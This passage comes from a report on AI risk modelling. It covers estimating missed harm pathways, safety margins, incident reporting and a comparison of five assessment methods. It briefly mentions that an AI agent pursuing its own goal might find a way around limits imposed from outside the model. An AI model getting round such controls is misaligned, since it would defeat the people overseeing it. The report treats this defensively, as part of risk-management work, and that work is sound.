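*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that experts who answer a broad question unaided may consider possibilities that a detailed breakdown leaves out. A company could therefore ask for both an overall estimate and a breakdown. If experts put all cyber damage from a model at $180 million and the listed pathways add up to $100 million, the $80 million gap is a rough estimate of the damage from unlisted pathways. That estimate would probably be too low, because people tend to underrate causes they can't see, as the experiment with car faults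 showed.

Two separate teams can also estimate how many pathways they have both missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. If one team finds 20 pathways, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. If both teams have read the same papers, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Even so, a small overlap would be a clear warning that many pathways are missing.

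### Safety margins

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five combine probabilities with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events, so they don't rely on finding every pathway.

A safeguard like this can work against causes that nobody predicted. At Three Mile Island, the thick containment building kept in most of the radioactive material, and it would have done so whichever valve had failed. Cutting an AI agent off from the internet limits what it can do whether a criminal has hijacked it, it has misunderstood its task, or it is pursuing its own goal. Touzet and colleagues point out that such guarantees are hard to give for AI because developers don't fully understand how their models work. Limits outside the model depend less on that understanding,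 but a capable agent may find a way around them, and many useful products need internet access.

A numerical margin is easier to apply but protects against less. If the company in the first example had doubled its $100 million estimate to allow for omissions, the new estimate would have exceeded its limit and the company would have stopped. But it had no way of knowing that doubling was enough. A margin on a capability threshold protects against even less. A company that expects danger at a score of 60 on a hacking test, and acts at 50, has allowed for errors in that test. It has no extra protection against manipulation, which the test doesn't measure.

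Margins are also hard to set for slow harms, because a company would first have to find something measurable that gets worse as the harm develops. Wisakanto and colleagues sensibly recommend "ample buffer" for unforeseen risks, but past experience is a poor guide to how large it should be. The builders of Fukushima, for example, had allowed for a tsunami, but the one that struck in 2011 was larger than they had planned for.

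### Incident reporting

Reports of real events can reveal pathways to harm that assessors missed, just as monitoring a drug after approval can reveal side effects. Collman and colleagues describe how oil companies investigate near misses, partly to find risks they didn't know about. For each risk they find, either the company plans how to reduce it or a manager explicitly accepts it.

Near misses are valuable as warnings because they usually outnumber disasters. If one in 50 agent break-ins does serious damage, there is a 98% chance that the first one won't. But a near miss only helps others if someone tells them about it. In September 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its operators also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. An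 engineer at the company that had built both reactors urged it to warn other plants, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

AI companies have similar reasons to keep quiet, including fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants suggested a neutral body modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because airlines hesitated to share data directly with their regulator. Participants also suggested legal protection for companies that report risks in good faith. This protection should probably not cover liability for the harm itself, or companies would have less reason to prevent it.

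Even a well-run reporting system would only capture harms that someone notices and can connect to AI. Databases of software flaws, for instance, typically don't record whether AI helped to find or exploit them. The system would give no warning of a catastrophe that wasn't preceded by milder incidents, and nobody would file a report about a slow loss of skill.

### The five methods compared

The table applies the perfect-user test for structural blind spots to each method and class of harm. Cumulative harm has the weakest coverage. Only scenario analysis fully represents it, and a scenario contains no number for the next stage to use. A chain of methods that starts with a good description of a cumulative harm will therefore usually stop representing that harm when analysts have to split it into steps.

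| Method | Emergent harm | Cumulative harm | Low-signal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Represented: a story can describe interactions and feedback | Represented: a story can follow gradual change over years | Partly: a story needs no past cases, but a small set leaves out most unlikely futures |
| Threat modelling | Partly: a chain can hold interactions in a fixed order, but not loops | Not represented: no single event does damage worth recording | Partly: a chain can include rare or delayed steps, but only on a known pathway |
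| Red-teaming | Partly: testers can run systems together, but can't cover every combination or the wider society | Not represented: each reply or action may be harmless | Partly: more trials can reveal rare failures, but not delayed ones |
| Delphi elicitation | Partly: experts can judge a named interaction, but separate ratings leave out how risks combine | Partly: a question can describe slow harm, but severity scales built on thresholds understate it | Partly: experts can suspect a harm before data exist, but have little basis for a number |
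| Risk matrix | Not represented: separate cells leave out the extra damage when risks combine | Not represented: one likelihood and one severity can't describe steady worsening | Partly: a rare harm fits if someone names it, but the cell hides how uncertain it is |
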